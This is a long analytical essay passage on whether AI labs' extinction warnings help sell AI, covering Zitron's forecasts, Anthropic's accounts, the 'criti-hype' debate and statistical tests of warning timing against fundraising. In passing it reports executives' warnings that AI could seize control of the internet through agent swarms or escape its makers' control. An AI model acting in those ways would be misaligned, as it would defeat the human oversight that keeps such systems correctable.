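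Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave six recent models tasks from its own employees' work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when people graded their work against that standard, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by humans. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a paid contractor.

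There is also evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but outsiders cannot check most of it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal data from Anthropic to estimate that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI's help with the research. However, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors, and METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A sceptic can fairly give the estimate less weight than the public tests.

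Zitron has since changed his position. In *Premium*, an essay published on the same day as METR's new horizons, Zitron (2026) accepts that language models are "a dangerous new tool in the armory of the average cybercriminal", but maintains that this disproves nothing in his "greater thesis" that people have overstated AI's abilities and returns. That thesis is much easier to defend than his 2024 position. The results from Epoch AI and Naam support it, at least against executives who talk as though models could already replace a research department. But models can fall short of their makers' promises and still get far better every year.

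### Luu's scorecard

Zitron's record as a forecaster matters because he asks readers to trust his forecast that the models will never amount to much. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without favouring right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He threw out predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that nobody could test, or that were almost certain to come true. On the remaining predictions whose dates had arrived, he found Zitron "wrong on roughly everything".

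Some of Zitron's predictions were badly wrong. He said in November 2024 that Google, Microsoft and Meta no longer knew how to grow. In 2025 revenue rose by 15% at Google's parent company and by 17% at Microsoft, and both grew faster in the first half of 2026. Zitron called Google's goal of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", but Gemini reached 750 million. He thought even $10 billion was an implausible price for Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, and it sold in 2026 for $60 billion, according to Luu, as quoted by Tsai. Asked when the AI bubble would pop, he answered, "No later than Q2 2026", but in November he described it as yet to burst.

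Some of these examples are consistent with a bubble. The sale of Cursor shows that Zitron misjudged buyers, but enormous prices are expected in a bubble, and the buyers may have misjudged Cursor. A free chatbot can have 750 million users and still lose money on many of them. Even Luu's table for Meta partly supports Zitron, because the company's revenue rose by 30% in the first half of 2026 while its operating profit rose by only 10%.

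The review has limits, several of which Luu admits. He scored the predictions alone, after four hours' sleep and with a low opinion of Zitron, and he expects that the review contains errors. He has already corrected one, where he had probably confused two OpenAI models. He also left out Zitron's prediction that within 12 to 24 months OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, because the company's own projections made this nearly certain. OpenAI did raise a lot more money. Leaving the prediction out is fair for measuring forecasting skill, but Zitron was right that the labs constantly need new capital, which is one of his main points.

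It is also common to be wrong about technology. HN Predictions' *The Ledger*, a site that grades forecasts from the programmers' forum Hacker News, finds that only 41% of 5,807 claims came true cleanly. Luu's stronger complaint is that Zitron is too certain. When someone says a chief executive should be fired over a target, the company should almost never go on to beat that target by half.

Luu also faults Zitron's arithmetic. Zitron had used a spreadsheet to estimate Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $3.6 billion, which seemed to suggest that the company's own numbers were false. The journalist Timothy B. Lee checked the spreadsheet and found that it left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice, and treated the two months from late August to late October as one. Luu reports that the discrepancy disappears when the dates are corrected.

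Zitron has given his critics short answers. When Vanity Fair asked about his wrong predictions, he said that he had learned a lot in the two years since 2024, according to *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* (Heer, 2026). In the November essay, he complains that anybody who calls a bubble early is told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". He has a point about bubbles, which can last for years after someone correctly identifies them. But this doesn't defend his claim that models had stopped improving, because later events can't change the fact that they improved in 2025.

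### From a bad bet to fraud

The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, from April 2026, traces how Zitron's reasoning about the business changed as the facts did. In 2024 he made a clear economic case that companies were hardly using AI, that it cost too much to run, and that the labs would run out of money unless the models improved a great deal. The article accepts that case but says the models then did improve a great deal. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about a thousand, and about 30% of the 500 largest American companies signed contracts with a leading AI start-up.

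By 2026 Zitron was relying more on accusations of fraud. OpenAI said in March that it was earning $2 billion a month. Zitron wrote "I don't have proof" but said he would bet that the company was counting free usage as sales. This accusation makes every later figure useless as evidence, because a reader who thinks the revenue is fake will also dismiss whatever the company builds on it. Zitron also argues that the labs are building far too many data centres and that many of those promised are not being built. The Argument notes that each problem would relieve the other.

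The essay calls the labs' leaders "not very trustworthy" and grants that competition could easily bankrupt OpenAI or Anthropic. It also describes a better way to doubt the companies, which is to accept that programmers pay for AI because it helps them and ask whether that market is big enough. America employed 1.9 million software engineers and testers in 2024. At the median engineer's pay of about $130,000, their combined pay was roughly $250 billion a year. Rolfes calculated for PitchBook that Anthropic alone would need $345 billion to $450 billion in annual sales by 2030 to justify its valuation in the spring. Even including programmers abroad, the coding market alone looks too small to support several such companies.

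### What the accounts show

The best evidence on the business appeared after most of these arguments were made. The Carnegie Endowment called Zitron's studies of AI finance "must-reads, even for his critics" when it introduced the podcast debate between Bateman and Zitron (2025), *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*. But he had to work from leaks and company announcements until autumn 2026, when Anthropic filed accounts with the American securities regulator. A false figure in those accounts can lead to prosecution.

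Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It made an operating loss of $567 million, or about three cents for each dollar of sales, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It had made an operating profit the quarter before. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, most of which was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

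These figures count against Zitron's account of the industry. *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* (Zitron, 2025) described an industry in which "everybody but NVIDIA and consultancies lose money", and in late 2024 he estimated that OpenAI was spending $2.35 to earn each dollar. More recently he told Vanity Fair that without the financial excess, language models are probably a $30 billion-a-year industry. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic alone would take in $68 billion a year. His estimate doesn't describe the industry today, but it could still turn out to describe what is left after a crash, because some of Anthropic's revenue may come from customers who are themselves spending investors' money.

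The same filing contains the strongest evidence for Zitron's side. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company can pay only if it keeps growing very fast or keeps finding investors. Its quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, which is still extraordinary, but nobody knows how long it will last. Tsai quotes a reader of Luu's review who expects heavy users to move much of their work to cheaper models that anyone can download, and who thinks language models will become a commodity.

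A lab may also have too little time to earn back what a model costs. Epoch AI compared the costs and revenues of OpenAI's GPT-5 over the whole time the company sold it. According to The Argument's summary, OpenAI earned more from the model than it spent on running it, but had not recovered the cost of developing it when the next generation replaced it. Zitron tends to say that each use of a model loses money. Epoch's analysis instead suggests that a company can make money from each model's customers and still fall further behind financially, because its rivals force it to start on an expensive successor.

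In late November 2026 the Bank of England also warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system, and called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank did not predict a crash, but its concern is close to Zitron's recent warnings about the debt markets.

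### A crash would leave the models behind

If the bubble bursts, that won't show that the fears about AI were overblown. In the late 1990s, investors paid huge sums for internet companies with little revenue because they expected the internet to be enormously valuable and assumed that these companies would capture the value. Pets.com collapsed and investors lost most of their money, but the internet still became bigger than the enthusiasts had imagined.

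A technology can be powerful enough to be dangerous while its makers earn very little, for example because competition lowers prices and customers keep the benefit. Luu makes the same point about AI's effects in general, arguing that if OpenAI and Anthropic both became worthless, the abilities of today's models would still change many things, and the only difference would be who got rich.

Some of the ways the labs could fail would even make misuse easier. If the commodity prediction comes true, models nearly as good as the best will become cheap enough for anyone to run on their own machines. That would ruin a company with $895 billion in bills, and it would also put capable models in the hands of people whom no lab can monitor or cut off.

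A crash would matter more for the warnings about superintelligence. Training future systems takes a great deal of capital, so a collapse in funding would probably delay them, perhaps by years. Anyone who fears superintelligence might welcome the delay, but the danger would return once investment resumed, unless somebody had worked out how to control such systems in the meantime. A lab running out of cash might also cut its safety work first.

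Zitron's financial premises have therefore held up better than his technical one. The labs do depend on a constant supply of capital and on very optimistic forecasts, although Anthropic now comes close to covering its operating costs. His suspicion about why executives talk as they do therefore still has some support. But his conclusion that the catastrophe will not happen required the models to be weak and to stay weak, and they have improved quickly since he first said they would not. The best remaining argument for a long wait before superintelligence is the models' poor judgement on open-ended work, which Epoch AI and METR both found. That supports a slower timetable, but neither the models' time horizons nor the labs' finances can show whether such abilities could ever lead to extinction.

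## Can warnings work as a sales pitch if the models are powerful and the speakers sincere?

Zitron's case depends on the models being weak and the executives insincere. Several other critics drop one or both of these assumptions and make only the benefit claim, that an honest warning about a powerful technology can still help to sell it. The models' progress since 2024 doesn't weaken this claim and may strengthen it, since people more readily believe a frightening description of AI when the AI they use works.

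### Criti-hype before it reached the executives

Critics often call such warnings criti-hype, defined as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype" (quoted in Seymour, 2026, *The extinction pitch*). Narayanan and Kapoor used the word for the 2023 pause letter. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced it in 2021 in an essay where he told critics of technology "You're Doing it Wrong".

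*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper about AI systems that cannot do what their sellers promise, gives the example of "emotion AI", software that supposedly reads people's feelings. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, which would require software that worked very well. Campaigners had to steer the drafters back to the harm emotion AI was already doing.

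Vinsel's targets were critics. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his later essay, from 2024, which scolds progressive academics for studying the latest hyped inventions when older technologies do most of the damage. He was ruder about the campaigner Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, neither of whom ran an AI company. They had written in the New York Times that "we have summoned an alien intelligence", and Vinsel said that both "bloviate free of empirical inquiry", according to Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*.

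The word was first applied to critics but has since been applied to sellers. Vice, announcing a podcast about Vinsel's idea, described threats of ruin as what people tell you "when they're selling something". Seymour writes that an industry saying its own product could wipe out humanity is "exactly what is meant" by the word.

Applying the term "criti-hype" to executives' own warnings is a natural extension, but it changes the accusation. The critics Vinsel described were gullible and gave companies free publicity. An executive who gives a warning is publicizing his own company, so readers start to suspect a motive that the original definition never mentioned. The term also presupposes that someone has exaggerated the technology's power, since otherwise there is no hype to feed. It therefore doesn't fit the argument that warnings sell AI even if AI really is dangerous.

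### Honest warnings with a commercial use

Seymour still argues that the warnings are overstated. He calls malevolent superintelligence a fantasy and argues that language models have no goals of their own. But he drops the charge of lying. He does not doubt that Coxon believes his own warning "in good faith", and he extends this to Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Jacobin first published the essay under a harsher title, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). According to the summary beneath that title, the insiders "mean" that their work "demands unprecedented investment".

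Seymour says that "the risk is the justification" for people who build AI despite thinking it has a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody. They reason that if careful people don't build it with constraints, careless people will build it without them. He traces this reasoning to the founding of OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Elon Musk, an early backer, was already saying that AI could make humanity extinct. So fear did help to bring in money, although OpenAI was then a non-profit whose donors could expect no return.

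Seymour's answer weakens Zitron's premise that anyone who believed the warnings would stop. Manhattan Project scientists knew how dangerous the atomic bomb was and kept building it, though they had no equity stake in it. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched a history of the project for their reasons and found them "eerily similar" to arguments AI developers give today.

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that warnings can help sell AI even if the models are powerful and the speakers sincere. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) quotes Coxon's insistence that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and replies that both the risks and the rewards can be real. In his view the doomsday talk is part of the sale, "intentional or not". He reasons that the most valuable companies in history must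 surely be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. He jokes that an AI capable of that can also handle some of your work emails.

*The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, published in The New Republic in May 2026, calls Dario Amodei's January essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", "a pitch deck too", likening it to the slides start-ups show investors. Amodei's essay describes five kinds of risk, from rogue AI to extreme concentration of wealth. The article adds that even leaders who wanted to stop could not, because staff would leave for competitors, investors would sue and China would carry on. But it questions Amodei's sincerity, because it finds his remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxes, too mild for a man who expects civilisation to be in danger within a year or two.

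The New Republic's main evidence is that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion seventeen days after the essay came out, timing the magazine calls "not coincidental". But investors probably need longer than 17 days to agree on a deal of that size, so the essay is unlikely to have caused much of it. Anthropic also raised money in the spring and in November. A company that raises money so often and writes so much about risk will usually have published a warning shortly before a deal.

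Paris Marx, a Canadian critic who presents the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, is closer to Zitron. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) makes the motive claim, that the companies spread this belief to enrich themselves, and compares the warnings to the plot of a science fiction blockbuster.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that technology companies spent years promoting the myth of brilliant men whose creations ordinary people cannot understand, and that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". If he is right, the executives sincerely believe their warnings, but that belief came from their own publicity.

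### From danger to value

Together these essays describe how an investor might respond to a warning. The investor infers that a technology that could kill everyone must be extraordinarily powerful, and therefore worth a fortune. If somebody is bound to build it, the investor concludes, the money should go to the company that takes the danger seriously. This reasoning is the same whatever the speaker intends. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) had already listed publicity and investment among the benefits that companies get from talk of existential risk, and pointed out that well-meaning academics could provide those benefits by accident.

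The first inference is fairly sound, because an AI system that escaped human control would have to be very good at planning and hacking, and customers pay for both. But ability in one field is poor evidence of ability in another, as Epoch AI found when it gave models its own staff's work, so the reasoning behind Serazio's joke about the emails is weaker than it sounds.

A warning can also be more believable than a boast. In a 2024 essay, quoted in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), Amodei explained that he had until then said little about AI's benefits, partly because AI companies that talk about them "can come off like propagandists". If he is right, people discount a seller's praise but treat a seller's warning as an admission, so a warning is a better way to convince them that the product is powerful. This works only as long as they assume that warnings go against the seller's interest,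 so each article that calls the warnings a sales pitch makes them slightly less effective as one.

The second inference, from power to value, holds only if the company can control what it builds and governments let it sell the result. Let p be the chance, in an investor's eyes, that a lab builds enormously powerful AI. Let s be the chance that it can then sell that AI without a ban, a disaster or ruinous lawsuits, and let W be what the company would be worth if it did. The investor's estimate of the company's value, leaving aside its present business, is then:

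value = p × s × W

A warning may raise p and lower s. If p rises from 10% to 15% while s falls from 90% to 80%, the value rises from 0.09W to 0.12W, an increase of a third. If s falls to 50% instead, the value drops to 0.075W. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same warning could attract one investor and put off another.

Extinction itself hardly enters the calculation. An investor who is choosing between Anthropic's shares and government bonds loses everything either way if humanity dies out, so only the futures with survivors in them affect the choice. This helps the critics, because it means that a warning of extinction may cost a company less than an admission that it could cause some smaller disaster, after which there would still be courts. (An investor may also prefer not to finance the end of the world, but that won't show up in a spreadsheet.)

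The third inference depends on the belief that somebody will build the technology regardless. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper about promises of AI that matches or exceeds humans' general abilities, argues that stories of both salvation and apocalypse encourage this belief. Together they make such AI seem "urgent and unavoidable", whether or not anyone can build it.

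The investor then has to pick a company, since a warning about AI in general helps every lab. The New Republic calls "we are the responsible ones" a "competitive moat", meaning an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy, but this one seems quite easy to copy. OpenAI began as the careful alternative to Google, and Amodei later left OpenAI to help found Anthropic as the careful alternative to OpenAI. *The Compulsory Imaginary* finds that Amodei also sets himself apart from other AI leaders in his writing. He criticises unnamed leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and then describes a glorious future at length himself.

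Carefulness also has to be profitable. It may be, if customers trust a cautious company more or if governments restrict less cautious ones. But an investor who wants only the highest return, and who is sure that somebody will build superintelligence, could just as well back the fastest-moving lab.

### What would count against the claim?

Only evidence about the warnings' effects could refute the claim that they work as a sales pitch "intentional or not"; private emails or confessions could not. The critics have mostly offered coincidences. According to a caption in Jacobin, the warnings haven't "hurt business". Serazio points out that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the pause letter of 2023. But Anthropic's sales grew enormously in the same period, and investors would have noticed that without any warnings about extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential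 Risk* (2025) asks whether talk of existential risk causes the investment. It also asks whether such talk explains technology executives' prominence in policy debates, and concludes that they probably owe it to the power and money they already had.

An experiment could separate the effect of a warning from the effect of the models' abilities. Researchers would show investors the same account of a lab's models, but add a catastrophe warning for half of the investors. If the warning didn't raise their offers, that would count against the claim that warnings benefit labs, at least with investors. A fall in share prices after a warning would also count against it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, concedes in passing that AI stocks fell during the warnings of September 2026.

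Serazio supplies some contrary evidence himself. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. The commercials show AI organising a book club or helping with a eulogy. Companies evidently leave extinction out of the messages they pay for and control. Serazio could reply that investors and consumers need different pitches, which is plausible. But he also argues that the public will adopt AI in every part of life only if it is "'kill us all' good", and the companies' own advertisers don't seem to share that view.

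The warnings may also have made AI unpopular. An article in Compact describes the argument that AI leaders lost the American public by boasting of apocalyptic powers to raise capital, but its writer instead attributes AI's unpopularity to Americans' love of liberty.

Calls for restraint are harder to interpret. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). They included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. In September Amodei wrote that the industry must "slow the pace" at which it improves its models. A start-up looking for capital does not normally ask the state to slow down its product. But a lab gives up little by asking until somebody agrees, and *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) points out that the labs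 went on to release even stronger models. Accepting a binding limit while rivals remained free would be much better evidence of a lab's sincerity. It still wouldn't settle the claim that labs benefit from the warnings, because a request to slow something down is also a sign to investors that it is moving fast.

Some critics seem to claim more than that the warnings benefit AI labs. Calling the warnings a pitch suggests that the benefit explains why people keep giving them. If nobody intends the benefit, that explanation requires a selection process, and a plausible one is that investors prefer founders who talk about the apocalypse. Those founders would then get labs and large audiences, and founders who make more modest claims wouldn't, without anybody planning it. If so, labs that warn of extinction should find it easier to raise money than more optimistic labs with similar products.

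The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that it was "demonstrably false" to call the warnings a corporate publicity stunt, because the concerns go back decades, to before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. He allowed that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to hype a product, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Even if the concerns predate the companies, money may have influenced which worried people ended up running a lab.

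### Cigarettes, oil and missiles

Most industries with a dangerous product deny the danger or keep quiet about it. In 1954 American tobacco companies bought newspaper advertisements saying they believed their products were "not injurious to health". Exxon's scientists forecast global warming accurately in the late 1970s and 1980s, and the company then spent years publicly casting doubt on it. In both industries the harm was a by-product that did not make the product more appealing, so admitting it could only reduce sales.

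Against that background, AI companies look very strange. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport accuses the labs of "doom trolling" and imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. The analogy is imperfect because a fire risk doesn't make a truck better at carrying things, whereas an AI system that could cripple a power grid is probably also very good at finding the faults that the grid's owner wants to fix.

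AI is like a weapon in that its dangers can help sell it. Arms makers advertise the range and force of a missile because the customer is paying for destruction. Warnings that criminals or hostile states could misuse a model work in a similar way, since a government or security team can infer from them what it could do with the model.

Warnings about loss of control don't fit this pattern, because people who buy weapons expect them to harm someone else. Newport describes Anthropic's researchers as saying that they are building a weapon of mass destruction and probably can't prevent themselves from deploying it by accident. No arms company would advertise its product that way. Such a warning presents the product as both powerful and possibly beyond its maker's control, and an investor could reasonably react to either claim. The makers of the atomic bomb also feared what they were building,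 but they worked for a government and didn't need to attract investors.

Critics could test the comparison with other industries. If companies advertise danger when it makes the product look strong and hide it when it makes them look careless, labs should volunteer warnings about superintelligence but say much less about pollution from their data centres or the bad advice a chatbot gives a suicidal teenager. Blog posts, interviews and essays would be better evidence than a prospectus, because executives choose what to put in them.

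## Do catastrophe warnings raise money?

Critics who call the warnings a sales pitch usually point to their timing. Their best-known example is Dario Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology", which The New Republic connects with the $30 billion Anthropic raised 17 days later at a $380 billion valuation. If the essay brought in that money, investors should have offered more after reading it than before. Readers can check this against press reports from the preceding two months.

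### The February round

GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, announced the deal on February 12, 2026, so the essay dates from January 26. But the Financial Times had already reported on December 2, 2025, that Anthropic was negotiating a private round at a valuation of more than $300 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Anthropic plans an IPO as early as 2026* (2025). TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic aiming for valuation of over $300bn* (2025) noted that this figure included a $15 billion commitment from Microsoft and Nvidia. By January 7, the valuation had reached $350 billion before the new investment, and GIC and the investment firm Coatue planned to lead the round. Anthropic was then seeking $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026).

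After that the price did not move, so the essay did not make Anthropic's shares more expensive. The $380 billion in the announcement includes the $30 billion of new cash. Without it, the investors valued Anthropic at $350 billion, the same figure Bloomberg had reported 19 days before the essay.

On January 27, the day after the essay, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was set to raise about $20 billion, twice its first target. The company expected to secure $10 billion to $15 billion as early as that day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Set to Raise About $20B in Fundraising Deal* (2026). Investors do not commit such sums overnight because of an essay, so most of the doubling must have come before it. The last $10 billion arrived over the next two weeks. The essay and the news that GIC, Coatue and Sequoia Capital were already investing may each have attracted some of it.

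In its press release, GIC (2026) gave a commercial reason for investing in Anthropic, calling it "the market leader in enterprise AI", meaning AI for businesses. Press releases are weak evidence, since no fund would announce that a warning about rogue AI had persuaded it to invest. But GIC had also invested in Anthropic's previous round, and its explanation is consistent with Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), which attributes the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers.

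### How often would the dates match by chance?

Suppose that a lab issues λ notable warnings a year, at random times. The chance that at least one of them falls in the d days before a funding announcement is then:

P = 1 − e^(−λd/365)

Here λd/365 is the expected number of warnings in d days, and e^(−λd/365) is the chance of getting none. With 12 warnings a year and a window of 17 days, the expected number is 0.56, and P, the chance of at least one warning, is about 43%. With 24 warnings a year P is about 67%, and even with six it is 24%.

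Twelve warnings a year seems a fair guess for Anthropic. After Amodei's January essay, co-founder Jack Clark predicted in May that by the end of 2028 an AI system would probably be able to build a better version of itself on request. In June the company suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Ortutay reports that in September Amodei warned that in six months to a year AI might be able to seize control of the whole internet with a swarm of agents. Including interviews and research papers would soon bring the count above 12.

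Critics can also choose among several deals. At 12 warnings a year, there is an 81% chance that at least one of Anthropic's three 2026 deals comes within 17 days after a warning. No one chose the 17-day window in advance, either. If the gap had been 25 days, The New Republic could have reported that instead, and it would have looked nearly as suspicious.

The magazine's second example looks more striking. Clark's prediction appeared in Axios on the same day in May that the Financial Times reported Anthropic's plan to raise tens of billions more. If there are 12 warnings a year, any one fundraising report has a 3% chance of landing on the same day as a warning. But newspapers often write about Anthropic's fundraising, and with 20 such reports a year, the chance of at least one same-day match is about 48%.

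Sometimes the fundraising comes before the warning. The June blog post appeared days after Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, and Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentioned it alongside the critics' phrase "doom marketing". If a warning looks suspicious whenever it appears within 17 days before or after a deal, the window is 34 days long, and even 12 randomly timed warnings a year give a 67% chance that at least one falls inside it.

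These calculations assume that the lab doesn't time its warnings around fundraising, which may be false. Anthropic could publish its gravest essays while investors are deciding whether to fund it, and the pattern would look much the same. We can't tell from the dates whether a company times its warnings or is always both issuing them and raising money.

### What would a proper study compare?

Since November 19, 2026, anyone has been able to buy Anthropic's shares on the stock exchange, so economists could now use a standard method called an event study. They would first write down a rule for what counts as a warning, before looking at any prices. For each warning they would then calculate how far the share price moved beyond what the wider market explains:

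abnormal return = R − (α + βM)

Researchers would first use ordinary days to estimate how the lab's share price usually moves with the market. The abnormal return on a given day is the difference between the share's actual change and the change this estimate predicts. Researchers would then compare the average abnormal return after warnings with the average after equally prominent optimistic statements, leaving out days when the lab also released a model or published its accounts. Warnings from outsiders such as Geoffrey Hinton would be especially useful, because a lab cannot choose when Hinton speaks.

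A single year of data would probably be too little. If the share price moves by about 3% a day for unrelated reasons, the average over 12 warnings has a standard error of 3%/√12, or roughly 0.9%, and the study would tend to miss any effect smaller than about 1.7%. Anthropic ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. An effect of 1.7% would be worth $30 billion, as much as the whole February round. Pooling data from several companies and years would help detect smaller effects.

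Nobody seems to have published such a study of AI warnings. There also seem to be no direct experiments on whether people think a model is more capable, or will pay more for it, when they are told it is dangerous. Both sides are therefore arguing from much weaker evidence.

One rough check is to compare Anthropic's valuation with its sales. If the warnings had made investors willing to pay more for each dollar of sales, the ratio should have risen. In February 2026, when Amodei put revenue at about $10 billion a year, investors valued the company at 38 times its annual sales. The ratio was about 21 that spring and about 22 at the November share sale, based on the third quarter's pace of sales, even though there had been many warnings in September. The check is limited because the ratio normally falls as a company grows and has less growth ahead of it, and warnings could also have helped the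 sales themselves. But sales grew faster than the valuation, so sales growth is enough to account for the higher valuation.

### The executives who don't warn

For years, most heads of the largest technology companies played down talk of extinction, though they would have had reason to join in if it were good for business. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, now Meta, was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped", and in 2023 that AI was much more likely to save people than to destroy them. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with humanlike general abilities. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia told the New Yorker the same year that AI worked no differently from a microwave, and that he had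 never worried about it.

Some leaders of large technology companies did warn about AI. Elon Musk has warned about extinction for more than a decade, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement. Sundar Pichai of Google conceded that year that humanity might at some point lose control of the AI it was developing. But no company gained more from the AI boom than Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, played down the danger by comparing AI to a kitchen appliance. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

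A critic can fairly reply that the companies that warn, OpenAI and Anthropic, have to persuade outsiders to fund them, whereas Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft pay for AI with profits from their other products. That is what we would expect if warnings help raise money. Another possible explanation is that people already worried about superintelligence were the most likely to found a lab devoted to it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind fits that explanation better, since he signed the 2023 statement even though Google funds his lab.

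Some of the unworried companies have also become Anthropic's backers. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested or committed billions of dollars. Unless their leaders have changed their minds, fear of extinction was not what persuaded them. (All three also sell things that Anthropic needs, so they have a reason to invest that other shareholders lack.)

### Altman and Amodei

Sam Altman's public statements about extinction became less alarming between 2015 and 2024, which doesn't fit the claim that such warnings raise money. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he began a blog post by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He signed the extinction statement in May 2023. By that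 November he was saying, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and he expected the best world ever. His September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" doesn't mention extinction, and the only drawback it specifies is disruption to jobs.

Over the same years OpenAI's need for money grew from what donors could give a non-profit to many billions of dollars. If Altman had thought that extinction warnings attracted investors, he would have had good reason to give more of them as that need grew. Perhaps he talked about doom while it helped him found a lab, and stopped when it began to alarm regulators and customers. Or perhaps he saw the models behave fairly well and worried less. Either way, by 2024 he did not act as if he needed fear to raise capital. OpenAI still gives warnings, though. In May 2026 The New Republic described it as a company that regularly sounds the alarm, and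 by then investors valued it at $852 billion.

Amodei moved in the opposite direction. At a conference in July 2023, according to Fortune (2023), he sorted his worries into three groups: bias and misinformation, which were already present; misuse of models in fields such as biology, which he expected within a couple of years; and, further off, the risk that models able to act in the world might become too autonomous to stop easily. In October 2024 he published "Machines of Loving Grace", a long essay on how well things could go, partly to correct his reputation as a "doomer". The darker essay of January 2026 and the September warning about the internet followed.

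One chief executive softened his message as his company grew, while the other's message became darker, and both companies reached valuations of hundreds of billions of dollars. Two companies are a tiny sample, but investors were evidently willing to invest in a leading AI lab whether or not its chief executive was warning of catastrophe.

### "Stop scaring everyone"

Reporting on what investors say in private mostly goes against the claim that warnings help raise money. In the summer of 2026, Amodei was preparing to meet the big money managers Anthropic wanted as shareholders. Some of them wished he would "stop scaring everyone" about existential risk, as one fund manager put it in *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (2026), by Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati. Some existing investors complained in private chats that his calls for regulation were hurting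 Anthropic and the rest of the industry. They also said they had little influence on him.

The same article, in The Information, describes a meeting with investors and advisers earlier that year, when public opinion of AI was very poor. One of the company's directors proposed winning people over by promoting benefits such as new drugs. Amodei refused. "The stakes here are more existential," he said, according to a person who was there. The director, at least, thought a positive message would serve the company better.

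These complaints are limited evidence that the warnings put investors off. Investors who like the warnings have no reason to complain to a reporter, and a fund manager who is about to buy shares may have a reason to talk down their price. The existing investors also invested whatever they thought of Amodei's speeches, so the speeches can't have been much of an obstacle.

Other complaints concern public opinion rather than share prices. In August the investor Gavin Baker argued that Anthropic's constant warnings were feeding a backlash against AI, according to Enterprise DNA, a business-advice site. Amodei replied that his comments had been balanced. Baker was objecting to talk of lost jobs and concentrated power, so his argument has little bearing on extinction warnings. Amodei did admit that month that AI had a crisis of trust, but he described a different fear. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers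 from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying people worry that companies or governments are "cooking up some new way to screw them over".

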